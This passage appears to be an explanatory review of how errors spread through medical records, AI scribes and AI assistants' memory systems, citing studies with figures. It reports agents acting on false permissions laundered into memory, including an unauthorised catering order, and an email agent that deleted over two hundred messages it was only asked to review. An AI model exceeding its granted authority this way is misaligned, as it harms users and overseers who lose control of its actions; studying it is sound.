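Medication reconciliation makes a similar check part of routine care. When a patient enters hospital, moves to another service or goes home, a clinician or pharmacist compares the recorded medications with other sources, such as the patient, the family doctor and the pharmacy. If they differ, someone finds out why and corrects the list. This could catch a drug the patient has stopped taking or one missing from the list. It is less reliable when the sources are wrong, for example if the patient can't remember a dose or the pharmacy has supplied tablets that the patient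 never took. It also leaves old notes unchanged, so a clinician could later copy the wrong dose from one of them.

A medication history can also cover allergies. Pharmacy technicians take these histories at the hospitals in Leeds, England, but *P62 Penicillin allergy de-labelling as part of medication history taking* (Hutchinson, Tariq and Denman, 2026) reports that many found the questions needed for a full allergy history too clinical. Their allergy records were therefore brief and incomplete, and patients could keep a false allergy label.

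### Removing false penicillin allergies

Penicillin allergy is probably the best-studied false entry in medical records, partly because a test can usually show whether it is true. About 5.6% of people in the UK have the label, according to Hutchinson and colleagues. If the label is wrong, doctors may needlessly avoid the best antibiotic.

Clinicians usually begin checking a penicillin allergy label by asking what happened. Sometimes the answer is enough to remove the label, for instance if the record names the wrong antibiotic. If an allergy is possible but unlikely, the patient can take a dose of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, under observation (an oral challenge). Patients at higher risk may need a skin test or a specialist. If the results are negative, someone has to delete the label from the record.

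*Rising to the Challenge* describes a programme at a US Veterans Affairs hospital that removed allergy labels from 53 patients. For 26 of them, the patient's history was enough to justify removing the label. Another 23 had an oral challenge, and four saw an allergist. None of the oral challenges in hospital caused a reaction.

In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, 84 of the 87 patients who completed allergy testing had negative results. The 87 were volunteers from a group of 1,284, so this doesn't show that 97% of all penicillin allergy labels are false. Some other patients in the project had already been tested elsewhere, but nobody had updated their labels.

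Even the clinic that performs the test may fail to update the record. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, describes an audit of 200 notes on drug challenges. In 13 cases the challenge was negative but the allergy was still on the patient's allergy list, and in one case it was positive but the allergy was not listed. Later reactions could justify some of the 13 entries. *Antibiotic Allergy De-Labeling* reports higher rates in other studies, with labels remaining after a negative assessment in up to 51% of cases.

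Labels can come back after clinicians remove them. The 2026 review also describes a study in which 117 patients had the label removed and 88 were fully followed up. Within a year, 15 of the 88 (17%) had wrongly regained it, even though the hospital used an integrated record system. Because the study was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%. The Veterans Affairs programme reported that the label wrongly returned for only one of its 53 patients, though it may have followed them for a shorter time.

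The likely reason is that the allergy is recorded in several places. After a hospital deletes it from its own list, it may remain in old notes and in the records of the family doctor, the pharmacy and another hospital. At the next admission, a clinician could find one of these copies and add the allergy again, thinking someone had left it out by mistake. Hirschtick had the same worry about the "PE" case.

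The patient's memory is another copy of the allergy label, and integrated software can't update it. Six months after testing in the PALACE study, 23 of 351 respondents (6.6%) still considered themselves allergic, and 34 (9.7%) said they avoided penicillin. If a nurse asks one of these patients about allergies, an honest answer could put the label back. Nobody has measured how often labels return in each of these ways. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022) note in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* that there are few data on how and why labels return.

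Restoring a removed allergy label is sometimes correct. In *PEN-DEL*, a project with older hospital patients, one of the 24 people who lost the label developed an extensive itchy rash eight days later. The team restored the allergy with details of the reaction, and told the patient's family doctor and pharmacy. A system that permanently blocked removed labels from being restored would therefore be dangerous.

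Replacing a false allergy with the test result and its date may be safer than leaving the entry blank. A blank can mean that nobody has asked about allergies, whereas a recorded negative test gives the next clinician a reason to question an old copy of the allergy. *Antibiotic Allergy De-Labeling* cites evidence that patient education, EHR alerts and wallet cards with the test result reduce how often false allergies are put back in the record. The alerts and cards address two likely ways this happens, since an alert warns the clinician and a card gives the patient a more reliable source than memory.

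### AI scribes

AI scribes could prevent some copied errors by drafting each note from a recording of the visit. Kashiouris and colleagues found that AI-assisted notes were less likely to contain copied text, and suggest that this may stop outdated or false information from spreading. But they did not check the notes for errors, including hallucinations (details the AI made up).

Clinicians also did not edit the AI's drafts any faster. Among those who wrote both kinds of notes, the typical editing time was 19.2 minutes with the AI and 18.4 minutes without it. This could mean they reviewed the drafts carefully, but editing time alone can't show whether they caught the mistakes.

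*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) was a small test of a scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong (about 2%), making 36 errors of commission and 10 omissions. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, but others could have been dangerous. The scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and it replaced one drug in a combined prostate medicine with a different one.

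Even at an error rate of 2% per detail, a history with 50 details would contain one error on average. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 commentary, cites hallucination rates of around 1% to 3%, but warns that studies define the term differently. Some count only false facts, while others include omissions. These rates therefore can't be compared directly with each other, or with the three errors per note that Grattan and colleagues found in copied text.

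Omissions seem to be common in notes by AI scribes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six scribes for primary care, and all of them left something out at least once. But clinicians leave things out too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), reviewers rated 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe in each pair. The AI's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The difference in accuracy is a total of three points across the 18 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

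Sound recordings also miss whatever nobody says aloud. Nearly all the family doctors interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) said that the tool did not summarise the physical examination correctly, so they had to type that section themselves. They also had to review and adjust almost every summary. Doctors could describe their findings aloud during the examination, but if they forget, they still have to notice the gap in the draft.

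The safety of these tools therefore depends heavily on the clinician who signs the note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), doctors audited random samples of their own AI-drafted notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. But a doctor who missed an error when signing the note could easily miss it again in the audit. An independent reviewer with the recording would be a better check, although the recording can't show what the doctor saw or felt during the examination.

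## How do errors enter an AI assistant's memory?

An assistant's memory system turns conversations into notes, as an AI scribe does. A clinician has to sign the scribe's notes, but usually nobody checks the assistant's notes before it uses them. In a test that scored each step of the memory process separately, most systems failed to store many of the facts they should have kept, so they had nothing to update when those facts changed. In a second study, useful notes got worse when a language model kept rewriting them.

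### One fact, three steps

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "My father takes warfarin, so he needs regular blood tests." Months later, the user mentions that the father's doctor has switched him to apixaban, another blood thinner. The memory system should store the first fact and later replace it, but an error can enter at any step.

| Step | The fact goes missing | It attaches to the wrong person | It is out of date |
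|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The system keeps the trip and skips the medicine. | It writes "User takes warfarin". | The user says, "He used to take warfarin but now takes apixaban", and the system keeps only the first half. |
| Storage | The software can't read the model's badly formatted output and saves nothing. | It files "takes warfarin" under the user's own health. | It saves no date, so a later reader can't tell how old the entry is. |
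| Update | While merging entries about the family, the system drops the medicine. | News about the mother's medicine overwrites the father's entry. | The father switches to apixaban, but the old entry stays. |

The example is invented, but researchers have described failures similar to several of these. In an illustration from Chen and colleagues, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots". Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemReader* that pronouns and half-finished statements often make sense only with earlier context, which many systems don't look up before they write an entry. If the user says only "he's on warfarin", the extracting model may have to guess who "he" is.

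*Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes tests of Mem0, an open-source memory system, with its default settings. The extraction model often produced badly formatted output when it tried to update or delete an entry, and some of these changes failed without warning. In the warfarin example, the old entry could remain even if the model correctly decided to replace it.

### Conversations with known facts

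To measure how often each step fails, researchers need conversations in which they already know all the relevant facts. For their test, HaluMem, Chen and colleagues invented 20 users and gave each one a timeline of events in which jobs, health and tastes changed. They listed what a memory system should store or update after each conversation, then used a language model to write the conversations. This produced about 15,000 facts, of which 3,122 were updates, and 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked a sample of 700 conversations and rated 95.7% of the facts and questions as correct.

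The researchers also planted 2,648 false memories, in which the assistant mentions something untrue about the user and the user doesn't react. A memory system should leave these out. The assistant might, for instance, say "since you take warfarin" to the user in the example, who is busy with the trip and doesn't respond to the remark.

HaluMem comes in two versions. The medium version has about 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation per user. The long version adds unrelated exchanges, such as general-knowledge and maths questions, which bring the total to about a million tokens.

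After each conversation, the researchers scored three things:

- **Extraction:** how many of the listed facts the system had stored, how accurate its entries were, and how many of the planted falsehoods it had left out.
- **Updating:** whether each changed fact was correct, wrong or missing among the ten most relevant entries.
- **Question answering:** whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could answer questions correctly from the 20 most relevant entries.

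GPT-4o also did the grading. These are the results for the medium version:

| System | Facts extracted | Accuracy of entries | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions right | Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
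| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

The remaining questions went unanswered because the memory lacked the information. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which came first.

### Mostly omissions

When a fact changed, the systems stored a wrong new version in about 1% of updates or fewer, but they missed between 37% and 94% of updates entirely. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to extraction, since a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update. They warn that the low rate of wrong updates may not mean much, because so few facts reached the updating step.

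The score doesn't distinguish between two kinds of missed update. The memory may still contain "Father takes warfarin", which is a temporal error, or it may contain nothing about the father's medicine, which is an omission. An assistant with no entry might ask what he takes, but one with the old entry has no obvious reason to.

The accuracy column also shows many errors of commission. Entries that matched a fact on the researchers' list scored between 86% and 92% for accuracy, but the extra entries did worse. MemOS produced 71,793 entries, nearly five times the number of listed facts, and the published figures imply that those not matching a listed fact averaged only about 14% for accuracy. Some of these may have been harmless filler that the automated grader marked down.

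An assistant's own mistake can also enter memory as a "fact" about the user, even though the user never said it. MemOS stored 55% of the planted falsehoods, Mem0 stored 43%, and Memobase, which stored little information overall, stored 19%. The "PE" case was similar in that nobody had asked the patient.

Unrelated conversation affected the systems differently. In the long version, the share of facts extracted fell from 43% to 3% for Mem0 but rose from 74% to 82% for MemOS.

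The question scores make the weaker systems look better than they are. Of the 3,467 questions, 828 (24%) are about something the user never mentioned, and the assistant should answer that it doesn't know. A system with an empty memory could get all of these right. This probably helps explain how Mem0 still answered 28% of the questions correctly in the long version.

HaluMem also doesn't measure how well a system retains facts over time. As *Route to Remember* (2026) notes, each question appears only in the session that first makes it answerable, so losing or garbling a fact later doesn't lower the system's score.

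### Which systems have improved?

At least two newer systems extract more than any of the original six. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested MOSAIC, which compares each new fact with related entries before saving it. On the medium version, MOSAIC extracted 84% of the facts, stored only 30% of the planted falsehoods and answered 73% of the questions correctly. It got 56% of the updates right, fewer than MemOS, but 83% on the long version.

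Kang and colleagues trained a small model, MemReader, to manage memory. It can store a statement, set it aside until the user says more, search old entries to work out who "he" is, or skip it. It extracted 97% of the facts and got 95% of the updates right, which would nearly solve the problem Chen and colleagues identified. Yet it led to correct answers on only 57% of questions, ten percentage points below MemOS, and wrong answers on 29%.

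Kang and colleagues conclude that better extraction benefits the whole process, but their question-answering results don't support this. One possible reason is that MemReader also stored about 81% of the planted falsehoods. Their table marks a low score for resisting these falsehoods as good, but by HaluMem's definition it is bad. A different answering model may also explain part of the gap, because they used GPT-4.1-mini and apparently took the other systems' scores from the original paper. Zhao and colleagues also copied those scores and used a newer model for their own system, so neither comparison is like for like.

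A correct entry also has to reach the model that answers. *SAGE* (2026) reports an audit of 763 HaluMem questions with another memory system. The store contained all the necessary facts, but the top ten retrieved entries included at least one of them for only 22% of the questions.

Progress isn't uniform. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that was trained with a checker for every update and still missed 49% of updates. *Fortunate Recall* found that a stronger extraction model reduced Mem0's made-up content from 45.1% to 33.8% on a different test, but Mem0 still often failed to forget what users had asked it to forget. The paper attributes this failure to the design of the memory store.

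### Lessons that get worse with practice

HaluMem mostly concerns facts about a user. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers general lessons that an agent draws from logs of past tasks and keeps revising. The agents did household chores and science experiments in text-based games, shopped on a simulated website, used simulated apps, and solved puzzles by working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. In the main experiments, the lessons came from successful attempts or correct solutions, so bad evidence can't explain the results.

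The lessons typically helped at first and then became less useful. On the shopping site, one method's score fell from 0.64 after 8 examples to 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory. The same pattern appeared when a programming agent had full control over its notes. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent solved 40% of the grid puzzles without memory, 58% at its best and 48% after 400 updates. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it went from 28% to 40% and then down to 18%. Measuring from the best result, chosen afterwards, somewhat exaggerates the decline, but the agent using DeepSeek still ended with a lower score than it had without notes.

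The most striking result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers let it build lessons from the correct solutions to these same puzzles, one at a time, over several rounds. Its success rate then fell to about 54%. (The paper's abstract says that it "fails on 54%", but the results show that it failed on about 46%.)

The fall from 100% may overstate the damage. A model doesn't solve the same puzzle every time, so if puzzles are chosen because it solved them once, it will tend to solve fewer of them on a second try. A larger experiment gives a better estimate, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Its average success rate was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. After ten rounds, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. If it still had a 50% chance of solving a given puzzle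 on each run, it would fail all ten only about once in a thousand times, so the lessons had almost certainly made some puzzles harder.

### Keeping the original episodes

Zhang and colleagues also gave agents the records of past tasks without turning them into lessons. In the household game, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks with no memory, 57% to 75% with three kinds of lessons, and 91% with the records. In the app tasks, the best lessons sometimes beat the records. A model had already condensed each app-task record, so that comparison is partly between summarising an episode once and repeatedly merging many episodes.

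For the grid puzzles, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update, to see which part of consolidation did the damage:

| What the model could do with its notes | New puzzles solved after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
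| Keep the original solutions instead of lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model solved 38.6% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports this. Banning rewriting by itself added 6.8 points, no more than the default setting's typical variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well added another 20 points, which suggests that flawed old lessons were shaping the new ones. This benefit disappeared when the model updated its notes after every eight puzzles instead of after each one. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the original solutions, so the model probably lost some information when it first turned solutions into lessons.

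The length of the notes doesn't seem to be the cause. Padding the prompt with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points.

One explanation is that current models are bad at deciding which lessons belong together. The models merged lessons from different kinds of tasks or removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. When they saw only one kind of task, they fitted their lessons too closely to those examples.

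In the household notes, an instruction lost the condition that limited when it applied. Only 8 of the 48 test tasks required examining an object under a desk lamp, but after 200 updates, 21 of the 38 entries contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp". The notes also no longer included a useful earlier entry, which said that cooling or cleaning an object is usually simpler than heating it.

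A lesson can also become too vague to use as the model rewrites it. In one run, the model saw a single puzzle, in which it had to recolour the largest object, and rewrote its lesson 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size". The last referred to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which is true but omits that the attribute is size.

### Copying and rewriting

Copy-paste preserves a statement's wording even when the facts change. Consolidation can update the facts, but it may also change the meaning. Suppose the assistant's memory contains "Father takes warfarin until his review in March". If the system carries this forward unchanged, it may be wrong by April, but the word "March" gives a reader some reason to check. A rewrite might shorten it to "Father takes warfarin", which gives no sign that it may be out of date. A later rewrite might merge it with other entries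 into "Family history of blood clots", which the user never said.

A copied phrase can lose its original meaning, as the "PE" case showed, but it is easy to search for. The ten-word search that Steinkamp and colleagues used could trace a copied sentence through years of notes, but it would probably miss most rewritten ones.

Consolidation has an advantage when someone corrects an error. The "PE" record contained one correction and many copies of the mistake. A memory system that merges duplicates could keep only the correction, but it could also keep only the mistake, and then its design determines whether anyone can recover the right version. According to *Mem++* (2026), Mem0 overwrites a fact when new information conflicts with it. Zep marks the outdated fact as invalid but keeps it (*TransMem*, 2026), so a reader can still see the earlier version.

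It is uncertain how far the results on lessons apply to facts about a user. A lesson has to be general to be useful, so there is a reason to remove details from it, whereas a fact such as "Father takes warfarin" needs no generalising. Still, the details most at risk in a lesson, such as when it applies, are similar to details in personal facts, such as who takes a medicine and when they started and stopped.

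### Fifty rewrites

Even a reliable rewriter could lose a lot over time. Assume that a detail, such as "until his review in March", has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, and that each rewrite is independent of the others. Its chance of surviving 50 rewrites is then:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So nearly two-thirds of such details would be lost, and half would be lost after about 34 rewrites. The 98% figure is an assumption for illustration, and real rewrites are unlikely to be independent.

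For one thing, some details are sturdier than others. Suppose that half of them always survive and the other half have a 96% chance each time. The average for the first rewrite is still 98%, but after 50 rewrites the share that survives is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.56

The fragile details disappear early, leaving the sturdy ones. The overall result is better than 36%, but that helps little if the fragile half includes the dates and names.

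Each rewrite also starts from the last one, so a detail that has become vague may be easier to drop next time. If "until his review in March" becomes "for now", the next rewrite may well leave it out.

Details can also disappear together. In one of Zhang and colleagues' household runs, the model merged 50 entries into one in a single update, shrinking the notes from 48,506 characters to 1,960. The strongest of the three models that used these notes completed 37 of 48 tasks just before the merger, 24 just after it, and 19 without any notes. If each rewrite had a 2% chance of erasing everything, any single detail would still have a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites, but the user would keep either all of the details or none.

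The system can also recover a lost detail if the user mentions the review again, or if the original conversation still exists and the system goes back to it.

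## Does a stored error change what the assistant does later?

False entries in an assistant's memory change its later behaviour. In one experiment, models that read a false permission acted on it in 99% of trials, and correcting the entry stopped nearly all of these actions. It is less clear how long stored errors last, or how often they come back after someone deletes the entry.

### Following old examples

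Some agents store finished tasks and use them as worked examples. Each record contains a request and what the agent did in response. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the records with the most similar requests. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks in network traffic.

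The health-record agent compared requests by turning each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two vectors *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The researchers also measured how closely each new answer resembled the one in the retrieved record. The two similarities rose together, a pattern the researchers call "experience-following". They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though all three models are old by late 2026.

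This correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied their old answers, because similar requests often have similar correct answers, and an agent that ignored its memory could produce the same pattern. A second test, on the driving agent, is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored answers with correct ones. The agent did worse with its own answers from the start, and when it stored everything, the gap grew over time. In another test, they added errors to the agent's starting memory and let it store nothing new. Its performance dropped within 500 tasks.

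They also compared four rules for what to store, always starting from the same memory:

| What the agent added to memory | Health-record questions right | Driving tasks successful | Network traffic classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

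Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although for network traffic the difference was only about 3 cases out of 1,200. The last rule, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, shows how much good records can help, but few agents in real use have an answer key.

Wrong records did not always do harm. When a language model judged which records to add, the health-record agent added about 1,780 but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records must have been wrong. It still answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as it did with the fixed memory. Perhaps the agent can still learn how to search the database from code with one wrong condition. The driving agent, however, did worse with the records the judge selected than with no new records.

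The effect of deleting records also depended on the quality of the judge. One method removed a record after several uses if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With accurate scores, this raised performance for all three agents, for example from 63.3% to 67.7% on network traffic. With the language model's scores, it lowered performance from 60.7% to 53.1% on network traffic and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving. Deleting records that the agent rarely used was safer. It shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 percentage points.

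Some of the deleted records were poor examples even though their requests closely matched the new ones. Xiong and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version of their paper that a record can seem correct and still mislead the agent. Someone who checked only whether each record was true would leave such records in place.

### An error that outlives its entry

Deleting a false entry may not stop the error from returning. Suppose a shopping agent stores the rule "the first search result is the best match" and then buys a lot of first results, some of which happen to be right. Someone notices the rule and deletes it, but the purchases are still in the agent's logs. A language model that later reviews those logs for lessons may write the same rule again.

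*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for cases where a wrong entry influences an agent's action, the agent logs that action, and a new entry drawn from the log repeats the error. In ordinary propagation, the agent only rereads the old entry. In the "PE" case, a prescription based on the false history could have led a clinician to restore that history after someone had deleted it.

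Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in agents that did household chores, shopping and science experiments in simulated environments. They traced each lesson to its "parents", the older lessons that the agent had in its context when it produced the logs that the new lesson came from. They also flagged a lesson as apparently harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't.

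In most of the six settings studied, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for household chores with Meta's Llama-4-Scout.

This is only an association, and difficult tasks could explain it. Suppose the agent is bad at heating food and has two correct lessons about it. It retrieves both mainly when it has to heat something, and it often fails at this, so both lessons get flagged. The newer lesson came from logs of heating tasks, so the older one is probably among its parents. The result would look like an inherited error even though neither lesson is wrong.

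The researchers did not compare the lessons' content, so they don't know whether any flagged lesson repeated its parent's mistake. A lesson could be flagged after only three retrievals, and the paper doesn't give the number of lessons in each group, so the 55 points could come from a few lessons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A better test would plant the same wrong rule in half of the runs, delete it after a while, and count how often it appeared afterward in each half.

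They also break the loop into three probabilities:

chance of storing a flagged lesson that has a flagged parent = *q* × *α* × *η*

Here *q* is the chance that a new lesson is based on logs from tasks where the agent was shown a flagged lesson, *α* is the chance that the new lesson then also deserves a flag, and *η* is the chance that the system stores it. If these were 50%, 40% and 90%, their product would be 18% for each new lesson. This alone wouldn't show that stored errors cause new ones, because lessons from tasks without a flagged lesson might also deserve a flag 40% of the time.

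Two controlled tests give some support to parts of the loop. In one, an agent attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps with useful rules, wrong rules or no rules. It succeeded 40% of the time with useful rules, 20% with wrong ones and 23% with none. The gap between wrong rules and no rules is about one task, which could easily be chance. In the other, the agent wrote guidance for each task and then either discarded it or stored it for later use. It did better in all four comparisons when it discarded the guidance, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Stored lessons can evidently do harm, but the agent may just have reused bad ones directly.

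The paper's title is also too pessimistic. Averaged across its nine main settings, agents with stored lessons succeeded 49% of the time, compared with about 41% for agents with no memory. Agents that kept only the logs did best, at 53.5%.

### Permissions nobody gave

An entry about what the agent is allowed to do is riskier than a bad example, because the agent may treat it as an instruction. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol tested this in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), using invented company records on purchasing, computer security and finance. One model read the records and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model saw only that memory and decided whether to carry out requests.

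In one of their cases, an approver lets an employee spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing database lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The database has no authority to change the permission, but the first model adds refreshments to the memory. The second model then places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

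At worst, the memory wrongly permitted 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. When it did, the second model carried them out in 99.0% of trials. The researchers then replaced the false memory with a correct one and repeated the requests. This time the model carried out only 1 of 390. Since nothing else changed, the false entries must have caused the actions.

The researchers chose models that made no mistakes when the memory was correct, and gave them no way to look up the original approval. The second model had only the memory to go on, so placing the order was reasonable, and the 99% figure is not evidence of carelessness. A model that could check the approval might have refused.

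Most of the false permissions came from updating the memory piece by piece. When the first model kept structured records and wrote them from the whole history at once, the agents carried out between 0.3% and 1.5% of unauthorised requests, depending on the field. When the model saw only its previous memory and the newest documents, the figure rose to between 10.5% and 45.9%. Sometimes the model mistook a comment for a new permission, and sometimes it failed to save a change, so an old permission stayed in force.

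Repeating an outdated permission made errors more likely, and copying medical notes might have a similar effect. In a separate set of purchasing histories, the memory wrongly allowed 0.5% of unauthorised requests when no later document repeated the old permission and 17.5% when two did. With four repetitions the figure was 13.4%, so the error rate doesn't seem to simply rise with the number of repetitions.

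Cerruti and colleagues also provide better evidence for one step in the loop that Wang and colleagues describe. They added a line about each of the agent's decisions to the company's records, then had the first model update its memory. A control group got the same number of updates with neutral content. Over three rounds, the model created 171 permission entries that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 in the control group. An agent's actions can therefore become false evidence of what it is allowed to do. They didn't test whether a deleted false permission would return.

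The log entries increased unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points. They reduced legitimate work more, by 14.3 points relative to the control group, partly because genuine permissions disappeared from the memory.

Omissions can be just as harmful. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which software condensed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

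### Which errors fade?

An assistant's false statement can affect later replies if the system saves it to memory or if the user believes it and builds on it. For example, a user wrongly told that a trip is in May might ask about the weather in May. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two routes.

They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each about things an assistant might remember, such as plans and preferences. At the third turn they gave the assistant either a correct reply or one with a single false statement. Each conversation then continued in four versions, with the error passed to the memory, to a simulated user, to both or to neither. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, generated the answers.

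The error soon became rare in ordinary replies. On the turn right after the error, it appeared more often than in the error-free conversations, by 58 percentage points with Qwen and 64 with OLMo. By the twelfth turn after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

But an error that had stopped appearing in ordinary conversation could still be in memory. When the researchers asked directly about the fact, the assistant kept giving the false answer for longer, especially with Qwen. A user who hears nothing more about a May trip might assume that the assistant has the right date, until they ask about flights and it uses May again.

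Errors that entered through memory generally lasted longer than those that entered through the user's next question. The type of information also mattered, with false preferences lasting longest in Qwen and false plans in OLMo. There were only about 20 conversations of each type per model, and the two models' results differed, so the types can't be reliably ranked.

The design of the memory made a clearer difference. The error gradually disappeared in the system where a model rewrote the whole memory after every turn, but it stayed in the one where the software stored each exchange separately. Rewriting could also remove true statements, as the earlier experiments on consolidation suggest, and the results don't show whether correct facts lasted any longer than false ones.

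A repair test also suggested that memory was the main cause. Three turns after the error, the researchers restored a clean copy of the memory, the conversation or both. Restoring the memory removed 70.2% of the error's remaining effect on direct questions, restoring the conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. This suggests that correcting a memory entry may not be enough if the current chat still contains the mistake. Starting a new chat might help, though the study didn't test that.

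These results apply only to errors that the system stored, because the researchers excluded conversations where it failed to store the error. The test also covered 12 turns of one conversation, whereas a saved fact can stay in an assistant's memory for months.

### When a model inherits a diagnosis

Language models now summarise medical records and suggest diagnoses, so they can repeat a mistake from an earlier note, as a clinician can. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with the hospital records of 300 patients. A language model rewrote a passage in one note and added a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model then summarised the hospital stay from this record and, for comparison, from a version with the same rewritten passage but no added diagnosis.

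The extra diagnosis reached the summary in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. With five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do.

The summaries almost always kept the word "possible" or a similar one, and stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. So the diagnosis spread but did not become more certain, whereas diagnosis momentum involves both. However, the study covered only one handover, and the next reader would find the same possible diagnosis in two documents.

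A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician expected five of them to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

Models are much easier to mislead by telling them that a wrong answer is correct than by giving them false evidence for it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested both approaches by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical exam questions. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the sentence supported.

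| Model | After false evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

A model can check evidence against its training, but a line in a note such as "history of PE" gives no evidence to check. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies also did not mention the assertion, so a doctor who read only the reply would often not know that the assertion might have influenced it.

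The statement's effect depends heavily on who it seems to come from. An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often than usual, but one attributed to the patient added only 4 points. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated consultations. For every model and dataset tested, the same wrong diagnosis, given after all the evidence, lowered accuracy more when it came from a clinician than from a lay person. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, the new diagnosis was the clinician's in 87.9% of cases.

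Trusting clinicians more than patients is usually sensible, but it would have been a mistake in the "PE" case, where the patient was right and the record was wrong. Models don't always discount what patients say. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, all six models became markedly less accurate when simulated patients held biased beliefs about their illness. A patient who keeps returning to a belief in conversation may be more persuasive than a single sentence in an exam question.

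Later evidence doesn't necessarily undo the effect of an earlier error. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. The models still gave the wrong diagnosis too much weight after receiving all the original evidence.

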